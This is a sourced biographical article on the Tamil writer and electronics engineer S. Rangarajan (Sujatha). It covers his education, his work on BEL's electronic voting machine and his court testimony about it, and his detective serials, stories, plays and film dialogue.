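# Sujatha (S. Rangarajan): Tamil Engineer, Novelist and Science Writer

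## Who was S. Rangarajan, and why did he write as Sujatha?

S. Rangarajan (3 May 1935 – 27 February 2008) was an Indian electronics engineer who became one of the most widely read authors in Tamil under the pen name Sujatha. He worked in the Indian government's civil aviation department and then, from 1970, at Bharat Electronics (BEL), a state-owned company in Bangalore, where he helped design India's electronic voting machine. He wrote fiction for most of that time. *Tamil writer Sujatha is dead* (2008), a Press Trust of India report published by Rediff, lists about 100 novels and 200 short stories. A blog profile, bajjithegreat's *sujatha complete profile* (2008), gives 250 short stories and adds ten stage plays and ten books on science. He also wrote dialogue for Tamil films.

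Popular fiction in Tamil came out mostly in weekly magazines. According to DT Next's *Sujatha Rangarajan*, most writers first published a novel in weekly instalments, and only afterwards did a publisher decide whether to make it a book. Many households tore out the pages and bound them themselves before then. The system suited Sujatha even though he had an office job. In an interview with the magazine *Theeranadhi*, quoted in Kirukkal's *Writer Sujatha*, he admitted that he had written many of his good stories in a hurry to publish, and that he never wrote the ones he meant to write at leisure.

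Most of the dates for Sujatha's early career come from one account, Tamil Wiki's *Sujatha*, an encyclopedia entry first published in 2022, fourteen years after his death. It is detailed and mostly consistent, but a few of its figures cannot be right. The novelist Era Murukan also wrote a book-length study of Sujatha, at the request of India's national academy of letters, the Sahitya Akademi, according to Tamil Wiki's *Era Murukan*. Zero Degree Publishing's *Era Murugan*, which uses the other common spelling of his name, also lists the book.

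### Srirangam, Tiruchirappalli and Madras

Rangarajan was probably born in Madras (now Chennai), though some accounts give his birthplace as Srirangam, a temple town beside Tiruchirappalli, about 300 kilometres to the south-west. Tamil Wiki places his birth in a house on South Street, in the Theppakulam area of Triplicane, an old quarter of Madras. Madrasnet's *Prolific Tamil writer Sujatha passes away* (2008), a blog's copy of an obituary from the day he died, also gives Triplicane. The Srirangam accounts probably arose because he grew up there. The Electricity Board kept posting his father to the interior of the state, so Rangarajan stayed in Srirangam with his paternal grandmother and attended the boys' high school there.

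His grandfather taught him classical Tamil literature, and his grandmother taught him the hymns of the Alvars, the medieval Tamil poet-saints devoted to Vishnu. He also produced handwritten magazines with a friend called Srinivasan Rangarajan, who later wrote film lyrics under the name Vaali. Sharing a name with another writer would later become a problem for him. He wrote about the town in *Srirangathu Devathaigal* ("Angels of Srirangam"), a series of short stories that the bajjithegreat profile traces to incidents there in the 1940s and 1950s. The stories are fiction, so they are not a reliable source for dates.

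From 1952 to 1954 he studied physics at St. Joseph's College in Tiruchirappalli and earned a B.Sc. Two of his teachers there influenced his writing. Joseph Chinnappa, who lectured in English, introduced him to British short stories and poetry. Ayyam Perumal Konar, whose study guides were known to generations of Tamil students as *Konar Notes*, taught him classical Tamil.

A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the aerospace engineer who became President of India in 2002, was a fellow student at St. Joseph's, and both men went on to the Madras Institute of Technology. Tributes often call them classmates, which fits their physics degree at St. Joseph's, but at the institute they were in different departments. Madras Musings' *Our own MIT* describes a photograph of Kalam among the aeronautics students of 1954–57, while Rangarajan was studying electronics. Tamil Wiki's entry mentions prize articles from their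 student years, Kalam's about building aircraft and Rangarajan's about infinity in mathematics.

The institute was then only a few years old. C. Rajam, an industrialist, had sold his bungalow to buy the land, a wartime airfield at Chromepet outside Madras, and opened the institute in July 1949 with 96 students. It used the old hangars as workshops and taught aeronautical, automobile and electronics engineering, and instrument technology.

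Rangarajan almost certainly did not earn a master's degree in electronics at the Madras Institute of Technology, although both Tamil Wiki and the bajjithegreat profile give him one. According to the institute's *Milestones of MIT*, its two-year postgraduate course in applied electronics began in August 1970, the same year he joined BEL. Before then, the institute taught a course leading to a diploma, the DMIT, which became a B.Tech. degree in 1978, when the institute merged with three other colleges to form what is now Anna University. The university's *Notable Alumni* page lists him under "UG - 1957 Batch", UG being the usual Indian abbreviation for undergraduate.

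So he held a B.Sc. and then an engineering diploma at roughly bachelor's level. It is understandable that the diploma has been mistaken for a master's, because the course took three years and, until 1996, the institute admitted only people who already had a degree.

The Press Trust obituary contains a plainer error, calling him an engineer "from IIT-Madras". The Indian Institute of Technology in Madras opened in 1959, according to Madras Musings, two years after he finished his studies. The obituary also gives his age at death as 73, but he was 72. These errors are small, but they are a reason for some care with the obituary's larger claim that he was "the key person behind" the voting machine.

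### Government service

After the institute, Rangarajan took the central government's competitive engineering examination for technical posts and came second in the country. Tamil Wiki is the only source for that ranking. He then joined the national radio service as a trainee, and later moved to the Civil Aviation Department as an air traffic controller at Meenambakkam, the Madras airport. Controllers direct aircraft by radio and keep them a safe distance apart. The job was more operational than design work, though knowledge of radio equipment would have been useful.

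He rose to Chief Technical Officer and moved to Delhi, though how long he spent there is unclear. Tamil Wiki gives fourteen years, but only thirteen passed between his leaving the institute in 1957 and starting at BEL in 1970, and those also included his radio traineeship and his posting at Meenambakkam. The fourteen years may be his whole time in central government service, counted from 1957 to 1970 inclusive.

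Delhi mattered to Rangarajan as a writer because he made friends there with a group of Tamil literary people, including the novelist Indira Parthasarathy and K. Kasturirangan, who edited the magazine *Kanaiyazhi*. He began a column on the magazine's last pages and signed it "Srirangam S.R.", after his home town and his initials. Tamil Wiki's entry mentions July 1956 alongside the column, apparently as the date the magazine was founded. The column cannot have begun then, because Rangarajan was still a student in Madras, and the date may well be a slip for 1965.

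In 1970, at 34 or 35, he joined BEL in Bangalore as an assistant manager. He rose to general manager of its research and development division, though accounts of his career don't give the dates of his promotions. Besides working on the voting machine, he took part in a study of missile technology, according to Tamil Wiki. He retired in 1993, the year he turned 58, and moved back to Chennai. He had been involved in films since the 1970s, but became a full-time screenwriter only after retiring. He also edited the weekly *Kumudam* for three years.

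### The first stories

By then *Kumudam* had been publishing his work, on and off, for three decades, but his first published story, *Ezhuthil Himsai*, appeared in 1953 in *Sivaji*, a small-circulation magazine that Triloka Sitaram ran from Tiruchirappalli. Rangarajan was a second-year student at most, and he signed the story with his own name. *Sivaji*'s contributors included Ku. Pa. Rajagopalan, one of the eminent Tamil writers of the period.

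His next story with a known date appeared nine years later. He had edited a friend's story, *Shushma Enge*, which *Kumudam* accepted, and seeing it in print made him want to write for the magazine himself. In 1962 *Kumudam* published his *Idadhu Orathil*, again under the name S. Rangarajan. Some profiles call this his first short story, perhaps because it was the first to reach a mass readership.

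He first used the name "Sujatha" for a detective serial in *Kumudam*, *Nylon Kayiru* ("Nylon Rope"). He expanded it from *Thanimai Kondu*, a short story he had written for the writer Nakulan's anthology *Kurukshethram*, and originally titled the serial *Seetu Maligai*. According to Sampspeak's *Nylon Kayiru* (2023), it began in August 1968 and ran for fourteen weeks. Rupa Publications, which published the English translation, also dates the original to 1968 in *Nylon Rope by Sujatha* (2025).

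### Why "Sujatha"?

Rangarajan took the pen name from his wife, Sujatha, whom he had married on 28 January 1963, five and a half years before the serial began. Tamil Wiki calls this an *allonym*, a pen name that already belongs to a real person. Three explanations circulate for why he wanted a new name. Tamil Wiki attributes two of them to Rangarajan himself but does not name the interview or essay in either case.

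One of the two explanations is that *Kumudam* already had a writer named Rangarajan, R. K. Rangarajan, usually written Ra. Ki. The Hindu reported in a profile of him that he served the magazine for more than forty years and belonged to a trio of staff writers who produced whatever the editor, S. A. P. Annamalai, wanted for that week's issue. He wrote novels, short stories and translations. A reader who saw "Rangarajan" at the head of a new serial in 1968 would naturally have thought of him. The German bookseller Hugendubel repeats this explanation in its blurb for one of Sujatha's novels, which shows how widely it has spread but adds no evidence for it.

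*Kumudam* had printed a single short story by "S. Rangarajan" in 1962, but a serial puts the author's name in front of the same readers every week for months. He took the new name in Ra. Ki.'s own magazine, just when confusion between the two men would have become a real nuisance, so the timing fits this explanation well. Pseudonyms were also very common there. Ra. Ki. told *The Hindu* that he had used at least ten himself.

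On another occasion Sujatha gave a different reason, that "Rangarajan" sounded old and he wanted something modern. Both reasons could be true, since he may have needed another name because a colleague was also called Rangarajan, and then chosen one that sounded modern to him. Neither reason explains why he chose a woman's name, or his wife's in particular.

Tamil Wiki itself prefers the third explanation, which it introduces with the words "In reality". It says he needed a pen name because the rules of his employment barred him from writing for outside publications, as his government job was closely tied to defence technology. It cites no rule and no statement by him. The dates also fit poorly. In August 1968 he was still in civil aviation, and the defence work it seems to mean was at BEL, which he joined two years later. If the rules forced him to use a pen name in 1968, it is also odd that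 he signed a story in one of the best-known Tamil weeklies with his real name in 1962, when he had very probably been in government service for some years.

Government employees could still get into trouble for writing. Charu Nivedita, a novelist whose legal name is Arivazhagan, worked for the postal department in Chennai and took a pen name because he was a government clerk. According to the newspaper profile *Times of India, 16.10.16* (2016), the department reprimanded him for his writing, denied him a pay increment and forced him to resign in 2001. Nivedita chose a female name partly because of Sujatha's example. The profile describes Sujatha as another government employee who used his wife's name, but does not say that he did so for protection. Nivedita's books, some of them about sexuality and incest, were also much more likely to upset a head of department than a detective serial was.

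In the same profile, Nivedita suggests that pen names also appeal because they remove the signs of caste and religion that an Indian name usually carries. "Rangarajan" carries such signs, and a dislike of its old-fashioned sound may have been partly a dislike of them, but this is a guess about a remark that survives only in paraphrase.

On this evidence, the clash with Ra. Ki. Rangarajan is the most likely reason for the change in 1968. Caution about his employer may have been a reason to keep the pen name after 1970, when his work did touch on defence. He gave long interviews to *Theeranadhi* and the magazine *Padigal*, among others, and a dated statement in his own words would be more reliable than any of the later accounts. He was known by the pen name in both careers. Anna University's list of distinguished engineers enters him, in the 1957 batch, as "Sujatha Rangarajan", which is also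 his wife's name.

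## What part did he play in India's electronic voting machine?

Rangarajan helped develop BEL's version of the electronic voting machine (EVM) and was the company's expert witness when a court first examined it, in 1982. His part was substantial, but smaller than the obituaries suggest when they call him the key person behind the machine. A second state-owned company, Electronics Corporation of India (ECIL) in Hyderabad, developed its own version, probably earlier, and industrial designers in Bombay later gave the machine its present shape. The best evidence for his role is a court judgment and an award citation. Neither BEL nor the Election Commission, the independent body that runs India's elections, seems to have published an account of what he designed.

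### How the machine records a vote

According to *EVM General*, from the Chief Electoral Officer, Haryana, the machine has two parts joined by a five-metre cable. The control unit sits with the polling officer and stores the votes, while the ballot unit sits in the voting compartment.

Rangarajan operated a voting machine in front of the judge in the Kerala High Court case *A.c. Jose v. Sivan Pillai* (1982), which concerned the first election to use the machines. The judgment therefore describes the process in detail. Before the poll, officials set the machine to the number of candidates, which was six in that election and could be as many as 56. The ballot unit's face had a printed sheet of the candidates' names and symbols, with a red lamp and a black button beside each.

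When a voter is ready, the polling officer presses a button on the control unit, which releases the ballot unit for one vote. The voter presses the button beside a candidate. The lamp beside that button glows, the control unit beeps and adds one to the candidate's total, and the ballot unit locks until the officer releases it for the next voter. If a voter presses two buttons at once, the machine records neither.

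After the last vote, the officer closes the poll so that the machine accepts no more votes. Officials carry the sealed control unit to a counting centre, open it in front of the parties' representatives and read out each candidate's total. In 1982, the count took about two minutes per machine, or ten including the forms and signatures.

Some details have changed since. BEL's product page, *Electronic Voting Machine*, lists a maximum of 384 candidates, with up to 24 ballot units. The manufacturers also limited the speed of voting to slow down gangs that seize a polling station and vote repeatedly.

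### Two companies, two machines

The idea came from the Election Commission of India. According to its 2017 status paper, *Electronic Voting Machines in India*, Chief Election Commissioner S. L. Shakdhar asked ECIL during a visit to Hyderabad in 1977 to study whether an electronic device could be used to conduct elections. ECIL had a prototype by 1979, and the Commission showed it to political parties on 6 August 1980. BEL had separately built a microcomputer-based machine for its own union elections, and in January 1981 it approached the Commission about manufacturing voting machines.

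*Leap of Faith*, an official history by the Election Commission of India, dates the two companies' independent prototypes to 1981. That date may refer to versions built to the Commission's requirements. The August 1980 demonstration has an exact date, so ECIL probably did have a working machine to show first. But it is unclear when BEL built its union machine, which could be even older.

By the spring of 1982 the Commission had 60 machines, but no law mentioned them. The government refused its request to use them. The Commission went ahead on its own constitutional authority and tried them on 19 May at 50 of the 84 polling stations in Parur, a constituency in Kerala.

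BEL made the machines for 42 of those 50 stations. An article in the Deccan Herald says that ECIL won the first order and that BEL became a second supplier only after Parur, but this is hard to reconcile with the court's figure. The same article mentions 200 demonstration machines that BEL gave the Commission for free, which may explain the discrepancy. According to *Leap of Faith*, the Commission had 196 machines in February 1983, all made by BEL.

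### Rangarajan in court

In Parur, Sivan Pillai, a Communist, beat A. C. Jose of the Congress (A) party by just 123 votes. Jose had led by 2,178 among the paper votes and Pillai by 2,301 among the machine votes, so the machine votes decided the election. Pillai himself had gone to court before polling day to stop the machines from being used. After losing, Jose asked the Kerala High Court to throw out the machine votes, arguing that the Commission had no power to introduce the machines and that they might credit a vote to the wrong candidate.

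One witness was "S. Rangarajan", senior manager for research and development at BEL. This is almost certainly Sujatha, since the name, company and kind of work all match, though the judgment does not mention his pen name. The judgment describes him as a physics graduate and "a post-graduate in Electronics", which is a loose but fair description of his diploma.

By then two of the BEL machines had developed a fault. When displaying the results, they should have stopped after the sixth candidate, but they continued to number 64, beyond their supposed capacity of 56. Rangarajan attributed this to "certain internal status information" and said it had not affected the totals for the six real candidates. The lawyers on all sides agreed that the readings matched the official forms. Rangarajan then reset both machines in the courtroom, using a button that is normally in a sealed compartment. ECIL's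 expert tried and failed to repair a machine from his own company that showed 8888 for every candidate.

Rangarajan also gave evidence about voters who arrive at a polling station to find that somebody has already voted in their name. With paper ballots, a court can use the numbered counterfoil to find the false vote and discard it, but the machines had no counterfoils. Rangarajan said that engineers could design a machine with additional instruments that allowed a court to trace a vote. The existing machines could not do this because the Commission had given specific instructions to protect secrecy. The problem made no difference at Parur, since only 18 people had reported finding their votes already used.

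The judge, T. Kochu Thommen, wrote that he was "much impressed by his testimony", and dismissed Jose's petition on 12 October 1982. But three of the 51 machines had gone wrong after the count, and he thought this raised serious doubts about the competence and devotion with which BEL and ECIL had made them.

The testimony shows that Rangarajan knew the BEL machine well enough to explain its faults under cross-examination and to fix them himself, but not that he designed it. A senior manager could have learned all this from the engineers who worked for him, though the fact that Rangarajan reset a machine in front of a judge suggests he knew it better than a supervisor would.

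### From the Supreme Court to every polling station

Jose appealed, and on 5 March 1984 the Supreme Court set aside the result for the 50 polling stations. Parur then voted again on paper. The Election Commission of India's *Legal History of EVMs and VVPATs* explains that the court ruled this way because the law required voting by ballot as the rules prescribed, and the rules described paper. The Commission could fill gaps in the law but could not override it. The judges declined to comment on the machines' merits or defects, so their ruling did not contradict Rangarajan's evidence.

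The Commission asked for a change in the law, which took nearly five years. In the *Oral Answers* (1987) of the Lok Sabha, parliament's lower house, junior law minister H. R. Bhardwaj said that the government had decided in principle to use the machines at the next general election. When an opposition member said the necessary amendment would take less than an hour, Bhardwaj disagreed, giving the example of a false vote that nobody could trace, a problem Rangarajan had discussed in court. Parliament authorised voting machines in December 1988, and the change took effect on 15 March 1989.

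From early 1988, a team under A. G. Rao at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Bombay worked on the machine's industrial design, starting from BEL's electronics. The Week's *Meet the team members who conceptualised the EVM* (2024) reports that the designers visited polling stations in Andhra Pradesh to see the conditions there. They chose tough plastics and made the voter's button an ellipse to recall a thumbprint. They also provided for the traditional sealing wax on top of the electronic seal, so that the parties could see the machine was secure. BEL and ECIL accepted the final design in March 1989.

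BEL showed the machine to the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, who suggested using it in 150 constituencies at that year's general election. Shukla's 2009 newspaper report, *EVM controversy*, describes what happened next, based largely on the recollections of Colonel H. S. Shankar, a former director of research and development at BEL. On 15 October 1989, two opposition leaders, V. P. Singh and George Fernandes, held a press conference in Delhi with a computer consultant. The consultant typed "3 + 3" into a computer, pressed Enter and showed the journalists the answer, 9.

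The demonstration clearly showed that a programmer can make a computer give a false answer, but the consultant did not use a voting machine, so it did not directly test whether anybody could change the program in one. Still, an election was weeks away, and the Commission dropped its plan.

Singh won the election and became prime minister. In January 1990 his government set up a committee on electoral reform, which recommended that technical experts examine the machine. S. Sampath, of the government's defence research organisation, chaired the expert group. One of its members, P. V. Indiresan of IIT Delhi, gave four research students five days to subvert the machine's program without damaging the machine externally. BEL gave them the circuit diagrams and design drawings but withheld the software. According to Shankar, the students gave up, and the experts then held a mock election to look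 for weaknesses in the procedure and found none. In April the experts unanimously recommended the machines.

T. S. Krishnamurthy, who became Chief Election Commissioner in 2004, remembers the test differently. In the Deccan Chronicle's *Safe to press*, he recalls Indiresan telling him that 40 engineers had broken open the machines and found no loophole. There may have been two tests, or one of the memories may be wrong. The version with the students was a fair check on what a clever outsider could do in a few days, but a much weaker check on an insider who knew the software or on somebody free to open the casing.

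The machines were reintroduced gradually, in 16 state assembly seats in 1998 and 46 parliamentary seats in 1999. In 2004 they replaced paper ballots in all 543 parliamentary constituencies. The Press Information Bureau's *Electronic Voting Machine* (2004) put the number needed at nearly 1,075,000.

### Defending the machine

Before that, the machines had to survive a court challenge in Sujatha's own state, which The Hindu's *Why did AIADMK, PMK, CPI, INL and AIFB (TN) challenge the use* (2024) describes. In February 2001 the AIADMK, one of Tamil Nadu's two main parties, asked the Madras High Court to keep the machines out of the coming state election, and several smaller parties followed. They argued that parliament had given the Commission too much power. They also raised fears of viruses, hacking and collusion between a voter and a polling officer, and asked what guaranteed that pressing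 a button gave the vote to the right party.

The Commission based its answer mainly on the chip. BEL and ECIL each wrote their own program, and the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi fused it permanently into the chip, so nobody could rewrite it afterwards, not even the two companies. The court upheld the law that allowed the machines, and the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal on 23 April 2001.

Defenders of the machines also point out that the ballot unit lists candidates alphabetically rather than by party. A party's candidate may be first in one constituency and fifth in the next, so a program written in advance to favour the first button would help different parties in different places. This is a good argument against the claim that machines could be rigged at the factory, but a weaker one against the claim that somebody could tamper with a machine after the list of candidates is known.

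Rediff's 2008 obituary reported that Sujatha had taken "great pains" to prove the machines' efficacy when suspicions arose "a few years ago". That wording suggests the arguments of around 2001, long after Parur. But the obituary gives no example of what he did, and neither The Hindu's account of the Madras case nor Shankar's recollections of 1989 and 1990 mention him. His evidence in Kerala in 1982 is therefore his only well-documented defence of the machine.

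The most serious technical criticism came after his death. In 2010, researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine could tamper with it, according to a column in Business Standard. In 2013 the Commission introduced a paper audit trail (VVPAT), in which a printer shows each voter a slip with the chosen candidate's name and symbol. Later that year the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to introduce the printers in phases, and by the 2019 general election they were in use throughout the country. In *Association for Democratic Reforms v. Election Commission of India* (2024), the court refused to bring back paper ballots or to order a count of every slip.

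### Who deserves the credit?

The weakest rival claim is the one made for M. B. Haneefa. Firstpost's *Electronic Voting Machine and its history with India* (2019) states that he invented the first Indian voting machine in 1980 and that it was first used at Parur in 1981. But the Parur election was in 1982, and the High Court identified BEL and ECIL as the makers of the machines used there. Haneefa may well have built a machine, since the same article mentions government exhibitions of his design in Tamil Nadu, but there is no sign that it led to the one India adopted.

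He was apparently also the M. Haneefa who joined the 2001 case against the machines as a manufacturer of electronic equipment. Quraishi, a former Chief Election Commissioner and hardly neutral, writes in *6 myths around EVM tampering* that Haneefa tried to demonstrate a flaw in the official machine in Bangalore in October 2007 and failed. Quraishi also says that Haneefa wanted to promote his own machine.

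ECIL's claim is much stronger. In domain-b's *ECIL bags EC order for supply of electronic voting machines* (2003), the company's technical director said the concept "evolved at ECIL", and the Commission's dates for the first prototype support him. Rao and his colleague Ravi Poovaiah deserve credit for the form of the machine voters now use, but they started work on it six years after Parur, and the electronics were BEL's.

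The most useful source on the BEL machine itself is a list of award winners, VASVIK's *Electrical & Electronic Sciences & Technology*. VASVIK, a Mumbai organisation that gives prizes for industrial research, honoured both the BEL and ECIL versions in 2002. The list names S. Rangarajan, Krishna Rao Venkatesh and A. Rudhiramoorthy for "development of Electronic Voting Machine (EVM) BEL model", and J. B. Venkataratnam and Gadde Raja Koteswara Rao for the ECIL model.

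The list places Rangarajan at the Sterling Group and Pentamedia, a Chennai graphics company, rather than at BEL. This does little to weaken the case that he is the writer, who had left BEL nine years earlier and was living in Chennai. His name comes first of the three, but this may reflect seniority as much as his share of the work.

Krishnamurthy, who had no obvious reason to play down a famous name, credited the engineers of both companies and described Sujatha as "one of the engineers" associated with the machine. On the present evidence, that is more accurate than "key person". Sujatha may have led the BEL team, given his rank and his appearance in court, but settling that would require internal BEL papers, as would establishing what Venkatesh and Rudhiramoorthy contributed.

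## What did he bring to Tamil fiction and film?

Sujatha brought the Tamil weeklies a fast, joking prose close to the way city people talked. He also created Ganesh and Vasanth, two lawyers who investigate crimes in more than 25 of his stories. His quieter work, about Srirangam and middle-class life, includes several plays, and some critics rate it above the thrillers. Film-makers at first used his plots, but from the 1990s he mostly wrote dialogue for other people's stories.

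### A murder in fourteen instalments

When Sujatha started writing, family melodramas and historical novels dominated the Tamil magazines, according to *An Interesting Thriller* (Swaminathan, 2017). His first serial, *Nylon Kayiru*, was a murder story set in Bombay. *Kumudam* ran it over fourteen weeks in 1968, so every instalment but the last had to give readers a reason to buy the next issue.

In the first chapter, a man enters a block of flats, takes the lift to the sixth floor and walks quietly down to the fifth, where Krishnan, a rich engineer and womaniser, lives. When Krishnan opens the door, the narrator says that he is not the hero and tells the reader to count to five hundred, by which time he will be dead. The visitor strangles him with a nylon rope. The reader has glimpsed the killer but does not know his motive.

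Each chapter also begins with an extract from the diary of an eighteen-year-old girl, which at first seems to have nothing to do with the case. This suited a serial because readers got a piece of a second puzzle every week, even when the investigation had hardly progressed.

The police arrest a man called Dev on circumstantial evidence and hurry him into court. His lawyer, Ganesh, discredits the evidence before the magistrate and gets him released. Girish, a Goodreads reviewer, saw this as a reference to Perry Mason, the fictional American lawyer famous for rescuing innocent clients in court. Ganesh then drops out of the story. A policeman finds the killer, although Rupa Publications advertises the translation as a book in which Ganesh must do so.

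The policeman is Ramanathan, a superintendent fifteen days from retirement after a 29-year career. His colleagues' haste annoys him, and he wants to finish with a success. He starts from the holes Ganesh found in the police case, so the arguments that freed Dev also help identify the murderer. The diary turns out to belong to Sunanda, a girl who killed herself, and the murder was revenge. When Ramanathan talks to the killer, he compares their conversation to a chess player going over a game with the opponent he has just beaten.

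Sujatha uses fairly little technical knowledge in *Nylon Kayiru*. He includes medical terms and courtroom procedure, and has Ramanathan reconstruct Sunanda's state of mind. But the solution depends a good deal on the superintendent's hunches, and at least one clue is awkward. A Goodreads reader asked why the killer's telephone number was in Krishnan's directory.

In his preface to a later edition of the book, Sujatha wrote that he could see many things to correct but had left them alone. He said he was no longer as young, or as eager to try new things in Tamil prose, as when he wrote it, and that he had given up any intention of reforming the world.

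### Ganesh and Vasanth

Vasanth first appeared five years later, in *Priya* (1973). Until then Ganesh had worked alone or with a woman assistant, Niraja. In *Nylon Kayiru* Ganesh is a charmer who makes the jokes himself, and several readers who came to it after the later books noticed that he filled Vasanth's role as well as his own. Once Sujatha had a junior to do the flirting and joking, he could make Ganesh the sober one. Vasanth keeps starting a dirty joke about a Mexican washerwoman, which Sujatha never lets him finish.

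In Rediff's *Remembering Sujatha* (2008), Sujatha answers a reader who asked how he had created the pair. He calls Vasanth "the composite of several young men I know". He describes Ganesh as an intellectual with some wit, some science and a deep fear of violence, and says that he himself is Ganesh. Fans often trace the pair instead to Vic Malloy, an investigator in the thrillers of the British writer James Hadley Chase, and Malloy's sidekick.

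Both accounts could be true. Sujatha may have borrowed the pairing of a serious boss and a lively assistant from Chase and based the characters on people he knew. DT Next also notes that his stories relied on established patterns from English fiction. But Ganesh appeared five years before Vasanth, so Sujatha did not take the pair ready-made from Chase in 1968, and many other detective stories use the same pairing. His own explanation is better evidence, though it fits the later Ganesh rather than the playboy of *Nylon Kayiru*.

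He made good use of the difference between the two lawyers in *Kolaiyuthir Kalam*, from about 1981. The title puns on *ilaiyuthir kalam*, Tamil for autumn, replacing *ilai* (leaf) with *kolai* (murder). The lawyers visit an estate outside Madras to check the papers of Leena, an heiress about to turn eighteen. They hear voices in empty rooms, and by the lake they see a ghost that looks like her. A corpse vanishes from police custody. Leena's uncle, who manages the estate, is the obvious suspect until somebody murders him halfway through.

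Ganesh looks for a trick, possibly one involving holograms, which are three-dimensional images made with laser light, while Vasanth argues for a ghost. Technical knowledge matters much more here than in *Nylon Kayiru*, because without it Ganesh would have very little to say against the ghost. Sujatha leaves the reader to decide who is right.

The novel also shows clear signs of weekly publication. On the Goodreads page for *கொலையுதிர் காலம்*, one reader praises the new mystery at the end of each chapter, and another complains that the middle repeats the same events. Others point out that nobody ever develops the photographs, finds a loudspeaker in the house or explains how a book moved by itself. One reviewer plausibly attributes these gaps to the serial form. The photographs may be an exception, because developing them might well have ended the argument between Ganesh and Vasanth, and the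 suspense depended on that argument continuing.

Some of the humour has aged badly. In a 2025 review on the same page, Vaideki Thayumanavan found Leena thinly drawn and objected to Vasanth's adult jokes about thirteen-year-old girls.

### The prose

Sujatha experimented with both the layout and the sound of words. In the murder story *Nylon Kayiru*, when the killer goes down to the fifth floor, the letters of *iranginan* ("he went down") are set one below another like stairs. Elsewhere in the book, a friend remarks that a telegram (*thanthi*) arrived only half an hour earlier (*munthi*). The narrator jokingly points out the accidental rhyme, calling it *ethugai*, a term from classical Tamil verse for rhyme on the second letter.

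He also used English words, written in Tamil letters, much as educated people in Madras used them in conversation. Krishnan, the murdered playboy, defends his way of life with "Try anything once!" in English, then says in Tamil that men invented the idea of limits. Sujatha uses the switch of language to show what sort of man Krishnan is, without describing him further.

Much of the humour comes from timing. After the court frees Dev, he and Ganesh go out to dinner, and Dev asks who really committed the murder. When the waiter arrives with the bill, Ganesh replies, "Could even be this guy" (translated by Ravishankar, 2015, in *Nylon Kayiru Review*).

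Ravishankar hears the same voice in the film *Aayutha Ezhuthu* (2004), for which Sujatha wrote the dialogue. A thug bursts into a house to fetch a young woman and quarrels with her parents. When an old neighbour holding a magazine interferes, the thug asks why he is meddling when he only came to read *Ananda Vikatan* for free. For "free" he says "OC", Tamil slang made from two English letters. From the insult, the audience also learns why the neighbour is there. It is a joke about borrowing magazines, a habit Sujatha's readers would have known well.

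Tamil Wiki describes his style as brief, playful and focused on the outside world rather than on characters' thoughts. It compares his short descriptions to Ernest Hemingway's, and likens his use of dots for silence and nouns as verbs to John Updike's. It also credits him with similes from aeronautics, although its example, "cobalt blue sky", is not specific to that field. He had Tamil models as well, including Pudumaipithan, a short-story writer of the 1930s and 1940s. In the *Theeranadhi* interview, Sujatha said that Pudumaipithan, like him, had needed urgency to write, and had probably written so much because he sensed he would not live long.

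### Srirangam and the stage

The Srirangam stories have the same light touch but no crime to solve. In *Arasu Pagutharivu Sangam* ("Arasu's Rationalist Society"), which Rediff quotes in translation, a young Brahmin called Varadarajan joins the Dravidian movement. The movement opposed Brahmin dominance and the influence of Sanskrit, so he changes his Sanskrit name to a Tamil one, A. V. Arasu. He makes speeches about Marx, Mazzini and Bertrand Russell in a small shop whose owner, Rangu, still calls him Varadu. His marriage then tests his principles.

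In another story, a son-in-law fails at one business after another, including homemade tooth powder and pain balm. A third is about an ineffectual man whose wife is involved with somebody else. Sujatha treats all these characters gently, and the comedy comes from knowing them rather than from surprise.

These stories also appeared in magazines, so magazine publication alone cannot explain why they differ from the thrillers. Kirukkal's blogger, citing Sujatha's biographer Desikan, writes that the main series began in *Savi* in the 1980s, that other stories appeared in monthlies such as *Kanaiyazhi* and *Kalaimagal*, and that *Ananda Vikatan* resumed the series in 2003. Sujatha could therefore return to the town when he had a story to tell. Each story was complete in itself, so he did not have to end it on a cliffhanger.

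His plays differed even more from the serials. Tamil Wiki names the American dramatists Arthur Miller and Tennessee Williams as his models, and praises the natural dialogue of *Dr. Narendranin Vinoda Vazhakku* ("Dr. Narendran's Strange Case") and *Singamayyangar Peran* ("Singamayyangar's Grandson"). Singamayyangar was the name of Sujatha's paternal grandfather.

The actor Poornam Viswanathan and his troupe staged several of Sujatha's plays. A blog tribute, *The loss of a stylist*, describes a double bill of two serious plays and attributes their disappearance to the popularity of joke-filled comedies. The plays may have lasted better as books. Vishy, a reader who had loved *Kolaiyuthir Kalam* as a teenager, enjoyed it less when he reread it as an adult, but the collected plays moved him deeply.

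### The serial that *Kumudam* stopped

In 1980 Sujatha began a serial in *Kumudam* called *Sivappu Karuppu Veluppu* ("Red, Black, White"). Protesters said it insulted the Nadars, a large caste community from southern Tamil Nadu, and some of the protests turned violent. Sujatha had to apologise, and *Kumudam* stopped the story. He later rewrote it without reference to caste, under the title *Ratham Ore Niram* ("Blood Is One Colour").

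Tamil Wiki, which gives the fullest account, does not quote the passages that caused the offence, so it is hard to judge how fair the complaint was. Serial publication made him more vulnerable to it, because readers were reacting to an unfinished story and a magazine under pressure could leave out the next instalment. The new title may have been his reply, but taking out every mention of caste was a concession.

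Tamil Wiki also attributes his popularity in the 1980s to a new generation that had lost interest in politics and put its faith in science and technology. That may well describe his keenest readers, but it fits awkwardly with the caste protest that forced him to abandon a novel at the start of the decade.

### Films

Tamil films usually give separate credits for the story, the screenplay (which arranges the story into scenes) and the dialogue. Profiles of Sujatha often confuse these credits. Rediff, for instance, credits him with the screenplay of *Kandukondain Kandukondain* (2000), an adaptation of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, but his credit was for dialogue.

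Directors first came to him for stories. *Gaayathri* (1977) was the first film based on one of his novels. It follows a sixteen-year-old bride who discovers that her husband's family has dark secrets. Panchu Arunachalam wrote the screenplay, and Jaishankar played Ganesh. The cast also included Rajinikanth, who would soon become the biggest star in Tamil cinema. He took over as Ganesh in the 1978 film of *Priya*.

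Another novel, *Karaiyellam Shenbagapoo*, became a film in 1981. In the story, a collector of folk songs arrives in a village and gets caught up in a treasure hunt. At midnight the villagers listen to the legend of a murdered wife who haunts her husband, while someone commits a real murder elsewhere.

In the late 1970s Sujatha wrote a serial about the film industry for *Ananda Vikatan*, called *Kanavu Thozhirsalai* ("Dream Factory"). The Book Review describes it as an unvarnished picture of the cruelty and sleaze behind the worship of film stars. Several of his stories had already been made into films by then, so he was writing partly from experience.

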